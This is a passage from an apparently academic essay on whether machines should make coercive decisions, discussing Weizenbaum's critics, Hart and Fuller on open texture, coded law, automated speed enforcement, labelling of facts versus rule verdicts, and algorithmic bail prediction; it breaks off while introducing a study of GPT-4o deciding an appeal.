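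### Six conditions for an objection

Weizenbaum had a serious worry, but he left so much of it unstated that his critics could answer him without settling whether a competent machine should judge people. The six conditions below are a construction from this debate, and nobody who took part in it proposed them. An objection to letting a machine make coercive decisions should:

1. find fault with the delegation and not with the standard;
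2. say whether it is contingent or in-principle;
3. not apply equally to a human clerk who has to follow rules;
4. say who is wronged, and how;
5. have weight against the claims of the people the machine protects;
6. say which decisions it covers.

An objection that fails one of these conditions may still be a good objection to something else. Its failure also does not justify the machine, because anyone who coerces people has to justify doing so.

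A moral objection to delegation has to fault the delegation itself, a requirement that comes from McCarthy's remark about tasks that nobody should do. Suppose a town installs cameras that fine people for sleeping on benches. Someone who objects that fining the homeless is cruel has a good objection, but it applies equally to a constable who issues the fines. To object to the cameras in particular, she has to find something wrong with their fines that would not be wrong with the constable's. She can test this by imagining a fair and careful constable who fines the same people under the same standard. If her complaint is just as strong against the constable, the town should change the standard.

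A moral objection to delegation is contingent if it would lapse once the machine or its use improved enough, and in-principle if it would stand even if the machine's verdicts were as good as the best human ones. Weizenbaum's argument shows how the two can be confused. "Always and necessarily" sounds like an in-principle objection, but at the end of the passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum says computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". That argument would allow a wise computer to sit as a judge, so the objection is contingent.

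*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that the problem with a computer's decisions is that they are different in nature, not that they are morally worse, because a computer that has never felt pain can know only superficially that torture is wrong. More accurate verdicts would not answer this, so the objection is one of principle, though it might no longer apply if someone built a computer that could feel pain.

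The comparison with a clerk rules out many familiar complaints about machines. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment, and a claimant who was in hospital complains that the computer took no account of this. A clerk with no power to make exceptions would have stopped the payments too. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer's decision would be "nothing more than a determined calculation", and that describes her work fairly well. If the claimant accepts that the clerk would also have wronged him, he is objecting to rigid rules. To object to the computer itself, he has to name something that the clerk has and the computer lacks. For example, she might feel ashamed, or tell her manager that the rule is absurd. He also has to explain why this matters even when she keeps quiet and stops the payments.

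*What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, credits Weizenbaum with another argument, that large AI programs are incomprehensible. Someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov. Incomprehensibility distinguishes such a program from the clerk, whose rule anyone can read. But the argument doesn't apply to a speed camera, and it may apply to an experienced judge who can't fully explain her hunches.

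When the verdict is correct, it can be hard to say who is wronged. Imagine a driver who parked on a double yellow line, got the usual fine, then learned that no person had looked at her case. She can't complain about the money, because she owed it. She might say that the council denied her recognition respect, which means treating someone as a person whose standing counts whatever their merits. Or she might say that somebody should answer to her for the decision. Moor accepts that a computer can be causally, but not morally or legally, responsible for a decision, and the philosopher Arthur Kuflik later examined further senses of "responsible".

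Weizenbaum handled this point better when writing about therapy than about judges. He identified two harms: a patient could come to see herself as an object, and a culture could come to think less of human beings. These are different complaints, because a patient can agree to the first risk for herself but can't agree to the second on behalf of everyone else.

The people a machine protects may have strong claims too. Suppose a court has ordered a man to stay away from his former wife. He wears an electronic tag, and the doors of her building lock whenever he comes near. If he objects that no machine should decide where he can go, his objection has to be one that somebody could reasonably put to her. General unease about machines would not be enough. How strong the objection has to be depends on what she would lose. He would need a stronger one to have the lock removed, which would take away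 most of her protection, than to have an officer check within ten minutes whether the doors locked by mistake. She would lose almost nothing from that check, so even a modest objection could justify it.

Some objectors will refuse to weigh the two sides. They may say that certain ways of treating a person are wrong no matter how many others benefit, as most people would say about framing an innocent man to prevent a riot. This is a respectable position, but they still have to explain why a machine's correct verdict is like framing an innocent man.

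Finally, an objection with no stated limits tends to cover too much. If no machine should ever decide what happens to a person, then traffic lights are wrong, and so are cash machines that refuse withdrawals from empty accounts. The limits should come from the reason behind the objection. Weizenbaum's examples were courts and psychiatry, but his reason was that some tasks demand wisdom. Even in a court, checking whether an appeal arrived within 28 days doesn't require wisdom.

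Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards can help to set limits on delegation, but how clear a standard is doesn't depend on how much is at stake. It is usually clear whether a visitor has overstayed a visa by a day, and the penalty may be deportation. It can be very unclear whether an online comment is rude, and the worst that happens may be that the website deletes it. Someone who objects to machines only where standards are fuzzy therefore has no complaint about the automatic deportation, while someone who objects only where the stakes are high has none about the deleted comment.

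### When a contingent objection is enough

Contingent objections often settle what people should do, even though better engineering could remove them. In 1976 McCarthy saw no reason why a computer could never be a good psychotherapist, but he also said that there was no existing candidate he would support, and that work on one was premature until people understood the mind better. If a hospital had asked McCarthy and Weizenbaum that year whether to let a computer treat its patients, both would have said no.

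People have to choose among the machines they have. A court can refuse an untested sentencing program without believing that no program could ever work, just as a patient can refuse an untested drug without believing that no drug could. McCarthy was fairly relaxed about the danger of trusting a program too much, and in 1986 he expected such overconfidence to be "rudely corrected". But improving the program later won't restore the three years someone has already spent in prison because of it.

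Moor puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the computer. They have to say what it is competent to do, how this has been shown, and why, given our basic values, it is better to use the computer than a person. He warns that economic incentives could discourage them from asking these questions. The burden may be hard to meet where standards are fuzzy. If experienced judges disagree about the right sentence for a burglary, no simple record of correct sentences can prove the program competent, so a contingent objection could last for decades.

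Anyone who makes a contingent objection has to say what would satisfy her, and reconsider the objection when the machine changes. For example, she might say she would accept a sentencing program whose sentences were as good as those of the best judges. If she still wants a human judge once such a program exists, she had another objection all along and has to say what it is.

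## Whether a rule stays the same when a machine applies it

The argument from accepted standards looks strongest for coded rules, because people have written the standard down and the program applies it the same way every time. But the argument assumes that the machine coerces people only where the standard requires it, and that applying a standard involves no moral decision beyond the one people made when they adopted it. Philosophers had reasons to doubt the second assumption long before computer programs existed.

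### Rules for applying rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant pointed out that someone who knows a rule still has to tell whether a particular case falls under it. A teacher could give her another rule for this, but she would need a further rule to apply that one, and so on without end. The regress stops only when she recognises a case without consulting a rule. Kant called this ability judgement, and thought that people could practise it but could not learn it from instructions. He wrote that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still go wrong in applying them.

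Computers seem to escape the regress because a person has already used judgement to turn the rule into a program that runs without any. Suppose a hospital manager tells her staff to remove disruptive visitors. A new porter asks what counts as disruptive, and she says shouting. He asks what counts as shouting, and she says anything above 85 decibels. A sound meter could then replace the porter's judgement, but the hospital would also remove a visitor who shouts that a bed is on fire. The regress ended because the manager decided in advance that loudness would stand for disruption for every future visitor.

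The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a related problem in the wording of rules. In a 1958 essay, he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is much less clear whether a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a toy car is one. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by doubtful cases that people cannot decide from the words alone. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature open texture.

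Hart thought that rules leave some cases unsettled for two reasons. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and because they have not foreseen a case, they have not decided what they want to happen in it. The people who banned vehicles from a park wanted it to be quiet, but they may never have considered how much quiet they would give up so that children could ride electric toy cars. When a child turns up with one, somebody has to choose. Hart also thought that rules settle most ordinary cases without any fresh choice, which is why people can follow them at all.

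Hart's view suggests that machines could sensibly handle the core cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a reason to think this division is hard to make. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but only someone who knows what the rule is for will notice that it is doubtful whether the rule should keep the truck out. The problem is more urgent with an ambulance, which an automatic gate that opens only for pedestrians would shut out while applying the word "vehicle" exactly as everyone uses it.

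### How the watchbirds' definition spreads

The engineers in Sheckley's story define murder as any violence by one living organism that breaks, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. The birds go on to attack people doing all kinds of ordinary things, and the wording allows every attack.

| What the watchbirds stop | Why the definition allows it | What a human judge would add |
|---|---|---|
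| A slaughterhouse worker killing cattle | Cattle are living organisms | Only a human being can be a victim of murder |
| An execution | The prisoner and the warden are both living organisms | A court has authorised the killing |
| A farmer whipping his horse | The definition includes "maltreating" | Cruelty is a different offence from killing |
| A man fishing to feed a starving family | Fish are living organisms | The family has to eat |
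| A surgeon making an incision | Cutting into a body is a way of breaking it | The cut is meant to save the patient |
| An engineer switching off a watchbird | Watchbirds do most of what living organisms do | Machines are not alive |
| A tired driver switching off his car | It is made of metal and it runs, like a watchbird | Machines are not alive |

The watchbirds could have made the attacks from the slaughterhouse to the operating theatre without learning anything new about what words mean. A cow is a living organism in the core sense of that phrase, so the people who chose it are entirely at fault. Open texture, the uncertainty about whether a word covers a borderline case, becomes a problem only when the birds have to decide whether machines are living organisms. Nobody had told them whether a watchbird is alive, and some evidence suggested that it is. Once they had counted themselves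 as living organisms, they could easily count a car as one too. Judges also extend rules from one case to a similar one, but a judge can ask why killing is wrong and whether that reason applies to a car.

The definition also leaves out the defences that criminal law allows. A justification makes an act permissible that would otherwise be a crime, as when a woman shoots a man who is about to stab her. An excuse leaves the act wrong but spares the person from blame, as when someone lashes out while sleepwalking. Necessity covers people who break the law to prevent something worse. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital, and the hypothetical case of a person under a restraining order who cannot get home because the only route crosses a bridge inside the forbidden area. To recognise any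 of these defences, a watchbird would have to consider the person's state of mind and what would have happened otherwise, as well as the violent act. The surgeon's patient dies under a watchbird's protection because the definition counts the incision as violence and leaves out the death that the operation would have prevented.

Because the definition of murder leaves out these defences, it makes even the watchbirds murderers. Once watchbirds count as living organisms, one that kills a wolf to save a rabbit is a living organism that has stopped the functions of another. Their original instructions allow them to kill a murderer when all else fails, but the definition makes no exception for such killings. If the watchbirds had applied it consistently, they would have had to start attacking each other.

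### Whether better drafting would be enough

Gelsen's dilemma was that if people cannot say what murder is and why, they cannot define it for a machine, and if they can, they do not need the machine. Only the first half is a real difficulty, and only if the machine needs a complete definition.

Macintyre thinks much less is needed. He says the birds only have to learn that "some things which look like murder are not murder". He seems to have a list of exceptions in mind, which would easily cover cattle and surgeons. Self-defence would be harder to add, because the bird would have to work out whether the danger was real and whether the force was excessive. Those are further standards to apply, so Kant's regress starts again.

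A better approach would be to define only the clearest cases and have the machine do nothing in the others. The engineers could have told the birds to act only when one human being is about to shoot or stab another. Applying that rule to an armed thief aiming at a grocer requires no general theory of murder. The bird would still knock down a shopkeeper who drew a gun to save her own life, so the engineers would have to decide how to treat self-defence. But they would have only a handful of hard cases to argue about, and they could do so before any bird left the factory, with people in the towns taking part.

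Tax offices show how much careful drafting can achieve. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority calculates what each person owes with a program written in its own programming language, which dates from 1990. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how researchers reconstructed that language and built new tools for it, including a compiler called Mlang, so that they could find mistakes and eventually prove that the program follows the tax laws. Mlang passed all 476 usable test cases that the authority's lawyers had written for 2018, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026). Researchers also coded the rules on family benefits in Catala, a language designed for coding law. Their results matched the official simulator, and they found that a different program had left out a rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that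 governments publish more law as code, so that a computer can evaluate it the same way each time, while court decisions remain in ordinary language.

This is good evidence that a program can apply a coded rule faithfully when the rule is arithmetic and someone has already settled the facts. A tax program can multiply a profit by a rate, but somebody must first decide whether a week in Nice was a business trip. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the legal scholar Harry Surden said that even TurboTax, which many Americans use to prepare their tax returns, depends on many judgements and design decisions that the US tax authority accepts more or less unquestioned.

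Where a statute consists mostly of words, people who code it separately tend to produce different programs. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into formal logic. When they worked independently, none of their rules matched exactly. Even when compared by meaning, only about half of their terms and 3 per cent of their rules agreed. These figures probably overstate the disagreement that matters to the public, because two programs can look very different and still give the same answer in every case. But the coders agreed more after settling on key terms, which suggests that some of the differences came from how they read the Act. *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, a study in which lawyers and programmers build tools to advise the public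 about a statute, also reports considerable variation in its preliminary results.

Lawyers who can read the code could check it against the statute. In a small study for *Catala* (2021), French lawyers reviewed American tax law written in the new language, and many would not certify that the code did exactly what the law specified and nothing more. The paper attributes this to their unfamiliarity with American tax law. That is plausible, but it implies that a person must know the law well to vouch for the program, and most of the people such programs fine don't know it that well.

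Coding a bad rule does not fix it either. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines European traffic regulations and finds that numerical rules in ordinary language often have extreme unintended consequences, some of which could also go unnoticed in code. For example, if a rule counted any minute in which a lorry moves as a minute of driving, a driver who crept forward once a minute during an hour-long traffic jam would have driven for an hour, though the lorry had moved for only a few minutes. A programmer could code this rule correctly without noticing the problem.

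### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit ought to be the easiest rule to code, since applying it only requires comparing two numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius on a commute of about an hour, added the speed limits along the route, and gave the data to 52 programmers. Each independently wrote a program to detect violations and issue mock tickets.

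*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (Ars Technica, 2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, and that they had two weeks. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and explained it aloud. *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a study of how ordinary people judge guilt, uses "the letter" for a law's literal meaning. A driver who uses a disabled parking bay without a permit breaks the letter of the law even if she can hardly walk.

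Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes results that ranged from no tickets at all to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. At one ticket per reading, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets for the one-hour trip, on a route that never had more than two police cars and often had none.

Some of this spread came from the instructions, since a programmer who follows the intent of the law will probably ignore small violations. But the programmers also had to make choices that the limit does not settle, such as whether to allow a margin above it and whether speeding for longer made the offence more serious. Hilly stretches added a difficulty, because the Prius crept over the limit there even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit.

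The choice with the largest effect was what to count as one offence. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver stays above the limit for 90 seconds. A program that counts the whole stretch as one offence issues one ticket, while a program that counts each reading issues 90. If the authority then installs a sensor that takes ten readings a second, the second program issues 900 tickets for the same driving. At £100 a ticket, the driver owes £90,000 instead of £100. Police officers rarely had to think about this, because an officer with a radar gun usually took one reading and wrote one ticket.

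This is direct evidence against the premise that applying a standard adds no moral decision. Deciding how many times to punish someone for a minute and a half of speeding is a moral decision, separate from the decision to have a limit. James Grimmelmann's *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* makes the related suggestion that we can learn something by thinking of programmers and computers as interpreters, like lawyers and judges.

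The experiment is weaker evidence about what a real police force would do. The programmers were students without legal training, and nobody was going to pay the fines. The researchers thought that programs would vary less if the authorities wrote a proper specification and tested the results. An authority that does this improves matters by taking the decisions back from the programmers, but it still has to make them. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2019) studies speed cameras in a suburb of Prague, where drivers were ticketed only from 14 km/h above the limit, a margin that the local police had set. Where the posted limit is 50 km/h, the cameras therefore enforce a limit of roughly 64. That may be a sensible policy, but the people who accepted the posted limit did not choose it.

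When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

### A hundred-pound fine at full detection

Even if a program copies the written rule perfectly, it can make the rule much more expensive to live under. Suppose the fine for speeding is £100 and the police catch one offence in 200. The expected cost of an offence is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught:

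£100 × 1/200 = £0.50

If cameras catch every offence, the expected cost of each one rises to £100, although the limit and the fine haven't changed. A driver who speeds 200 times a year used to pay about £100 a year and would now pay £20,000. She would probably slow down long before paying that much. If she cut her offences to one a year, she would pay no more than before, but her journeys would take longer and she would have to watch her speedometer constantly.

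A defender of the cameras could reply that people accepted the speed limit and never acquired a right to break it unpunished 199 times out of 200, just as burglars cannot complain when the police get better at catching them. This is a fair reply to a driver who claims a right to her old chance of escaping a fine. It does less to show that people have already accepted the new system, because lawmakers who choose a fine often have the chance of detection in mind. When the police catch few offenders, the fine has to be large to deter anyone. Once the cameras catch everyone, a fine of 50 pence would have the same expected cost as the old one. The authority may well want a higher fine so that drivers slow down more than they used to, but that would be a new policy, which it should have to defend.

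Lawmakers may also have set the limit itself expecting that the police would not enforce it strictly. Peter Van Doren lives near a Maryland motorway with a limit of 55 miles an hour, and says that anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, he suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be an "optimal hypocrisy", in which activists get the strict law they asked for. Hartzog told Ars Technica that there is "law on the books and law on the street". If most people have accepted only the law on the street, a machine that enforces the law on the books is not applying a standard they have accepted.

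Drivers would have the same complaint if a town hired 200 times as many traffic officers and told them to fine every offender, so the complaint isn't about machines in particular. No town could afford that many officers, but cameras make it cheap to fine every offender. The complaint would lapse if the authority reconsidered the limit and the fine before it switched the cameras on.

### The case for imperfect enforcement

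Hartzog and colleagues think some inefficiency in law enforcement is worth keeping for its own sake. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that an authority that automates one of these should generally keep or add inefficiency and indeterminacy elsewhere. Inefficiency means enforcement takes time and effort, so officials must choose which offences to pursue. Indeterminacy means the result does not follow automatically from the data, usually because a person can decide otherwise.

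In Modesto, California, cameras photographed cars that seemed to have run a red light, and police officer Steve Silva then checked each case. He rejected about 20 per cent of them. Most of his reasons concerned the evidence, such as a blurred photograph or a large vehicle blocking the view of the line, but he also dismissed cases that were "just real close". Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer at the scene saw the offence and personally issued the ticket. This keeps much of the inefficiency of enforcement by officers and gives up most of the benefit of a camera.

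One argument for keeping people involved is that programmers have to decide in advance how a system will respond to everything. Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato's *Statesman*, where a speaker says that no law can prescribe exactly what is best for everyone, because people and their actions differ too much. In one of their everyday examples, a repair crew forgets to take down an electronic sign for a construction zone, and a robotic car drives at 15 miles an hour on a motorway because of it, whereas a police officer would see at once that the crew had gone home.

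They also argue that a society needs some room for people to break the law, and mention Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. King went to jail openly, and his protests did not depend on the police failing to notice him. A state that punished every offence would have made his campaign harder, but one that physically prevented every offence would have made it impossible, which is a good reason to treat prevention as a separate problem. According to Robohub, Hartzog himself said at the 2013 conference that perfect prevention was even more troubling than perfect enforcement.

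The law professor Michael Rich, whose article *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) Hartzog and colleagues quote, calls designs that prevent a crime altogether "impossibility structures". An example is a car that measures the driver's blood alcohol and will not start if it is too high. Rich considers drunk driving the easiest case, because the crime requires a car and is largely defined by a measurement, and the harm is severe. Even so, he finds complicated constitutional, legal and policy problems, and he expects more as such designs spread to other crimes. He lists speeding among the next candidates.

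Washington State has already taken that step for repeat speeders, with a device that limits the speed of their cars. The Autopian explains that drivers can override it three times a month, in case it applies the wrong local limit. Presumably a driver on the way to hospital could also use an override. The limiter is also meant to replace harsher measures, such as a driving ban that could make someone lose her job. Preventing an offence can therefore be kinder to the offender than punishing it, a point often missing from arguments for imperfect enforcement.

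Those arguments are stronger for some offences than for others. For speeding, a margin above the limit probably does little harm. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, says that getting drivers within 5 to 10 miles an hour of the limit can reduce serious crashes, and that the benefits are greater when the police target the worst offenders. Nobody would defend a similar margin for murder. If a watchbird stopped only real murderers, Gelsen could not reasonably object that society must allow a few murders to leave room for freedom. He could still ask for a bird that leaves people free to defend themselves.

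### Who benefits from leniency

Officials who are free to be lenient can be lenient to some people and not to others. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor whom Hartzog and colleagues quote, argues that stereotyping is especially dangerous in the police because of the authority they hold. If officers repeatedly single out members of one racial group, she writes, they alienate the whole community. Traffic stops are often a pretext to look for evidence of another crime, so widespread automatic enforcement could change policing dramatically by making many stops unnecessary. Hartzog and colleagues accept that discretion has these problems and that removing it has advantages in some areas.

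Evidence from Chicago supports Joh's concern. In a 2024 study in the journal PNAS, Wenfei Xu and colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate the racial make-up of drivers on particular roads, then compared it with that of the drivers who got speed-camera tickets there and of those whom police stopped. Black drivers' share of camera tickets was fairly close to their share of traffic, but their share of police stops was much larger. The comparison is imperfect because police stop people for many reasons besides speeding. Still, it is hard to explain the gap entirely by how people drive, because cameras on the same roads recorded a much smaller disparity.

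If an officer lets a driver off with a warning but would have fined a Black driver for the same offence, the warning is a privilege, and a camera that fines both drivers treats them more fairly. A defender of imperfect enforcement can answer that leniency does not have to depend on an officer's mood, because the authority can program the camera to allow every driver a margin of 10 km/h. This works for minor violations, but a fixed margin cannot account for a man who is rushing his wife to the maternity ward. He needs someone to listen to him, and that person can be prejudiced. The authority could instead train a model on the decisions of human officials, but the model might learn their prejudices too. German law is more cautious and allows fully automated administrative decisions only where officials have no discretion.

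Cameras can also burden some districts more than others. Reporters at ProPublica found that households in mostly Black and Latino parts of Chicago received camera tickets at a higher rate than households in mostly white parts. This is compatible with the PNAS study, because the study compared drivers with other people on the same road, while the reporters compared the places where car owners lived. A camera can treat everyone who passes it alike and still stand on a road that mostly Black drivers use. Road design also matters, because drivers tend to go faster on a wide, straight road than on a narrow one with parked cars and crossings, even if the limit is the same. And a £100 fine is a much heavier penalty for someone who earns £300 a week than for someone who earns £3,000. City officials decide where to put the cameras, how to build the roads and how large the fines are, so they could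 change who bears the burden without changing the program.

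## Whether a system trained on human judgements reproduces them

A landlord who wants to keep unsuitable dogs out of a block of flats can show photographs of dogs to a few hundred people, record which ones they would turn away, and train a model to give the same answers. This is learned judgement, and it seems to avoid the trouble with coded rules, because nobody has to write down in advance what makes a dog unsuitable. The people looking at the photographs settle the borderline cases one by one. If the model then gives the answers those people would give about new dogs, the landlord has a better claim to be reinforcing human decisions than the watchbirds' makers had.

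### Asking about the dog or about the rule

Suppose the landlord's rule excludes dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive. He could ask people whether each dog breaks the rule, or he could ask only whether it has any of these features and let the computer infer whether it breaks the rule. The second method may appeal to him because factual answers look more objective, and he may be able to get them cheaply from photographs that someone labelled for another purpose. If applying the rule involves nothing more than identifying these features, both methods should exclude the same dogs.

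In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether systems trained on human judgements reproduce them. They wrote four short codes, modelled on real ones, for clothes at work or school, school meals, dogs in flats, and comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which would break it. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited online workers in the United States and Canada to label them.

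Some workers never saw the code. They answered yes or no to three factual questions about each item, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. Other workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer. Each item received labels from twenty people in each group, which produced 40,000 labels of each kind per code. In all, 3,373 people took part.

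| Items | Features that break the code | Extra violations when people answered only factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| Meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
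| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The factual answers produced more violations under every code. The averages include many items, such as a man in a suit, on which nearly everyone agreed. When items were compared one at a time, the two methods gave significantly different results for only 3.5 per cent of the comments, but for 37.8 per cent of the meals. Among the meals that people found hard to agree on, the figure was 63 per cent.

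The gap remained when the researchers gave another group the factual questions with some context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or a school. They were testing whether people who had read the code judged differently because they knew more about the situation, since a skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a nightclub. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about violating the code or complying with it, or whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons.

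Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a rule has been broken. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the rule may harm its owner, whereas wrongly calling it large only misdescribes the dog. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the premise that applying a standard adds no moral decision, because people answered differently when asked whether something broke a rule, even a very simple one.

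### How factual answers make a harsher judge

Suppose a tenant has a 25-kilogram dog. When 20 people answer only factual questions about it, 12 say it is large. When another 20 read the landlord's rule and judge whether the dog breaks it, 8 say it does. If the landlord excludes a dog whenever at least half the labellers' answers count against it, a model that perfectly copies the factual answers would exclude this dog, while one that perfectly copies the verdicts would let it stay. Both models reproduce the answers they were trained on, so the tenant loses her dog only because the landlord asked labellers for facts about the dog instead of asking whether it broke the rule.

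Balagopalan and colleagues found the same tendency in real models. They trained image and text models on each kind of label and scored them on new items against the verdicts of people who had read the code. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate than those trained on verdicts and wrongly reported more violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For the comments, where the results were noisier, replacing the factual labels with verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 per cent.

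The landlord could be less harsh by raising his threshold, so that he excludes a dog only if 70 per cent of people say it has one of the features. He would then allow the 25-kilogram dog, but a single new threshold would probably still give the wrong result for many others, because variation in the factual answers did not closely match variation in the verdicts.

The landlord could also say that the harsher model is right. If the rule says "large" and most people call the dog large, perhaps the people who would let it stay are too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it. But with this answer, the landlord is claiming that the machine follows the wording of the rule, and he can no longer claim that it gives the verdicts people would give.

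The gap may be a different size in courts or on social networks, because the codes were fictional, the researchers picked items in which at least one of the features was arguably present, and the judgements had no real consequences. It is also unclear how many systems in use rely on the shortcut. The researchers strongly suspect it is standard practice, but they could name only a few likely examples, including software that checks clothing on construction sites and software that supervises online exams, because developers disclose so little about their labels.

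### Forecasting an event instead of a verdict

The best-known study of outcome prediction, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), examined bail decisions using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict failure to appear in court from recorded facts such as previous convictions and the current charge. They then ranked defendants by predicted risk and compared the ranking with the judges' decisions.

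Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. In a simulation that released the same number of people, starting with those at lowest predicted risk, failures to appear fell by 24.7 per cent. Courts could instead have jailed 41.8 per cent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the records of similar people whom judges did release. They used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to check that these estimates were not badly wrong. They said the figures showed the size of the possible gains and were not a proposal to let algorithms make the decisions.

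These numbers are impressive, but they can't support the claim that the machine only reinforces judges' decisions. All of the gain comes from cases where the ranking differs from those decisions. If the model had reproduced every decision, the same people would have been jailed, with the same results.

A defender could answer that the model reinforces the law rather than the judges. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear. If legislators really wanted nothing else to count, a better forecast applies their standard better. This is a good answer. Predicting an outcome could count as applying an accepted standard only when the standard itself requires officials to forecast that outcome.

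Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may still weigh other aims. They might care about racial equality, or worry much more about a violent crime than a missed hearing. The researchers found that releasing people in order of risk could also reduce racial disparities, and that every category of crime fell. These findings address two aims that appear in the records, but not the case of a judge who releases a baby's only carer at a level of risk for which he would jail someone else. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study, notes that the researchers also did not assess whether a judge should set bail or how much it should be.

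A court can have an accurate forecast and still not know what to do. In earlier work, Kleinberg and others compared some policy decisions to taking an umbrella, where you only need to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply in their critique of predictive optimization that they found no real case of this kind. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make him more likely to do so. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of missing court, one because he plans to leave the country and the other because he has no transport. The forecast is the same for both, but only the second needs a lift to court. Wang and colleagues think forecasts make courts more likely to lock people up, because that is the response a forecast most easily supports.

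They also give an example of a forecast that becomes inaccurate when it is used in a new place. The developers of one pre-trial risk tool used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool's thresholds put too many people in jail. Better local data could fix that fault, but no amount of data would turn a forecast of missed hearings into a decision about what to do with someone who might miss one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which all four critics later wrote with a much larger group, treats predicting and intervening as different problems.

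Officials often override an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to measure whether these overrides add useful information or bring back human bias and error. The method judges decisions by how accurately they predict the outcome. If a judge releases a defendant who cares for a baby, knowing that she may miss court, and she does miss it, the decision counts as a mistake.

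### A copy of the judges that did better than the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that fits the defence much better. They trained it on judges' decisions to predict whether a judge would release a given defendant. They then simulated releasing defendants in order, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to release. These simulated decisions outperformed the judges' real ones by a wide margin.

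The result is surprising because the real judges could see the defendant and the model could not. The researchers concluded that the things that made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as a bad mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly made their decisions worse. A judge who learned this about herself might well prefer the model's decisions to some of her own. This is the kind of evidence a defender needs to support the claim that a machine gives verdicts people would endorse on reflection.

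But the researchers scored the imitation on what happened after people were released, so some of the departures from the usual pattern that they treated as noise may have been acts of mercy. And, as Wang and colleagues put it, a model of past judgements inherits all the limits of human judgement except inconsistency.

### Precedent and sympathy

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text, including published legal opinions, so in one sense they have learned from more judges than any bail model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would decide an appeal as judges do.

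They reused an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for human judges. It involves a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, adapted from a real one at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal has four versions, which differ in whether they portray the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Thirty-one US federal judges had taken part in the original experiment, and law students had also done it.

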